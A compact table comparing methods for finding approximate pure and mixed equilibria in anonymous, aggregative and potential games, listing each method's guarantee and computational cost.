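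| Game | What the method finds | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, influence bound δ, m strategies | pure 2mδ-equilibrium | try every division and solve a flow problem | polynomial for fixed m |
| Anonymous, influence bound δ, two strategies | pure 3δ-equilibrium, or 2δ with exact payoffs | binary search on the count | about n log n payoffs |
| Aggregative, small influence, short summary | pure, with a tolerance that shrinks with each player's influence | guess the summary | polynomial for a summary of fixed length |
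| Anonymous, payoffs can jump | mixed, tolerance n^(−a) for any a below 1 | search over distributions of counts | polynomial for fixed a and m, but probably not at 1/n |
| Small influence, δ = 1/n, two strategies | mixed, tolerance near ⅛ | gradual adjustment by each player | about log n queries, with a large constant |
| Potential game, ε above 0 | pure ε-equilibrium | moves that gain more than ε | fewer than n/ε moves |
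| Potential game, ε = 0 | pure Nash equilibrium | improving moves | can be exponential; PLS-complete |
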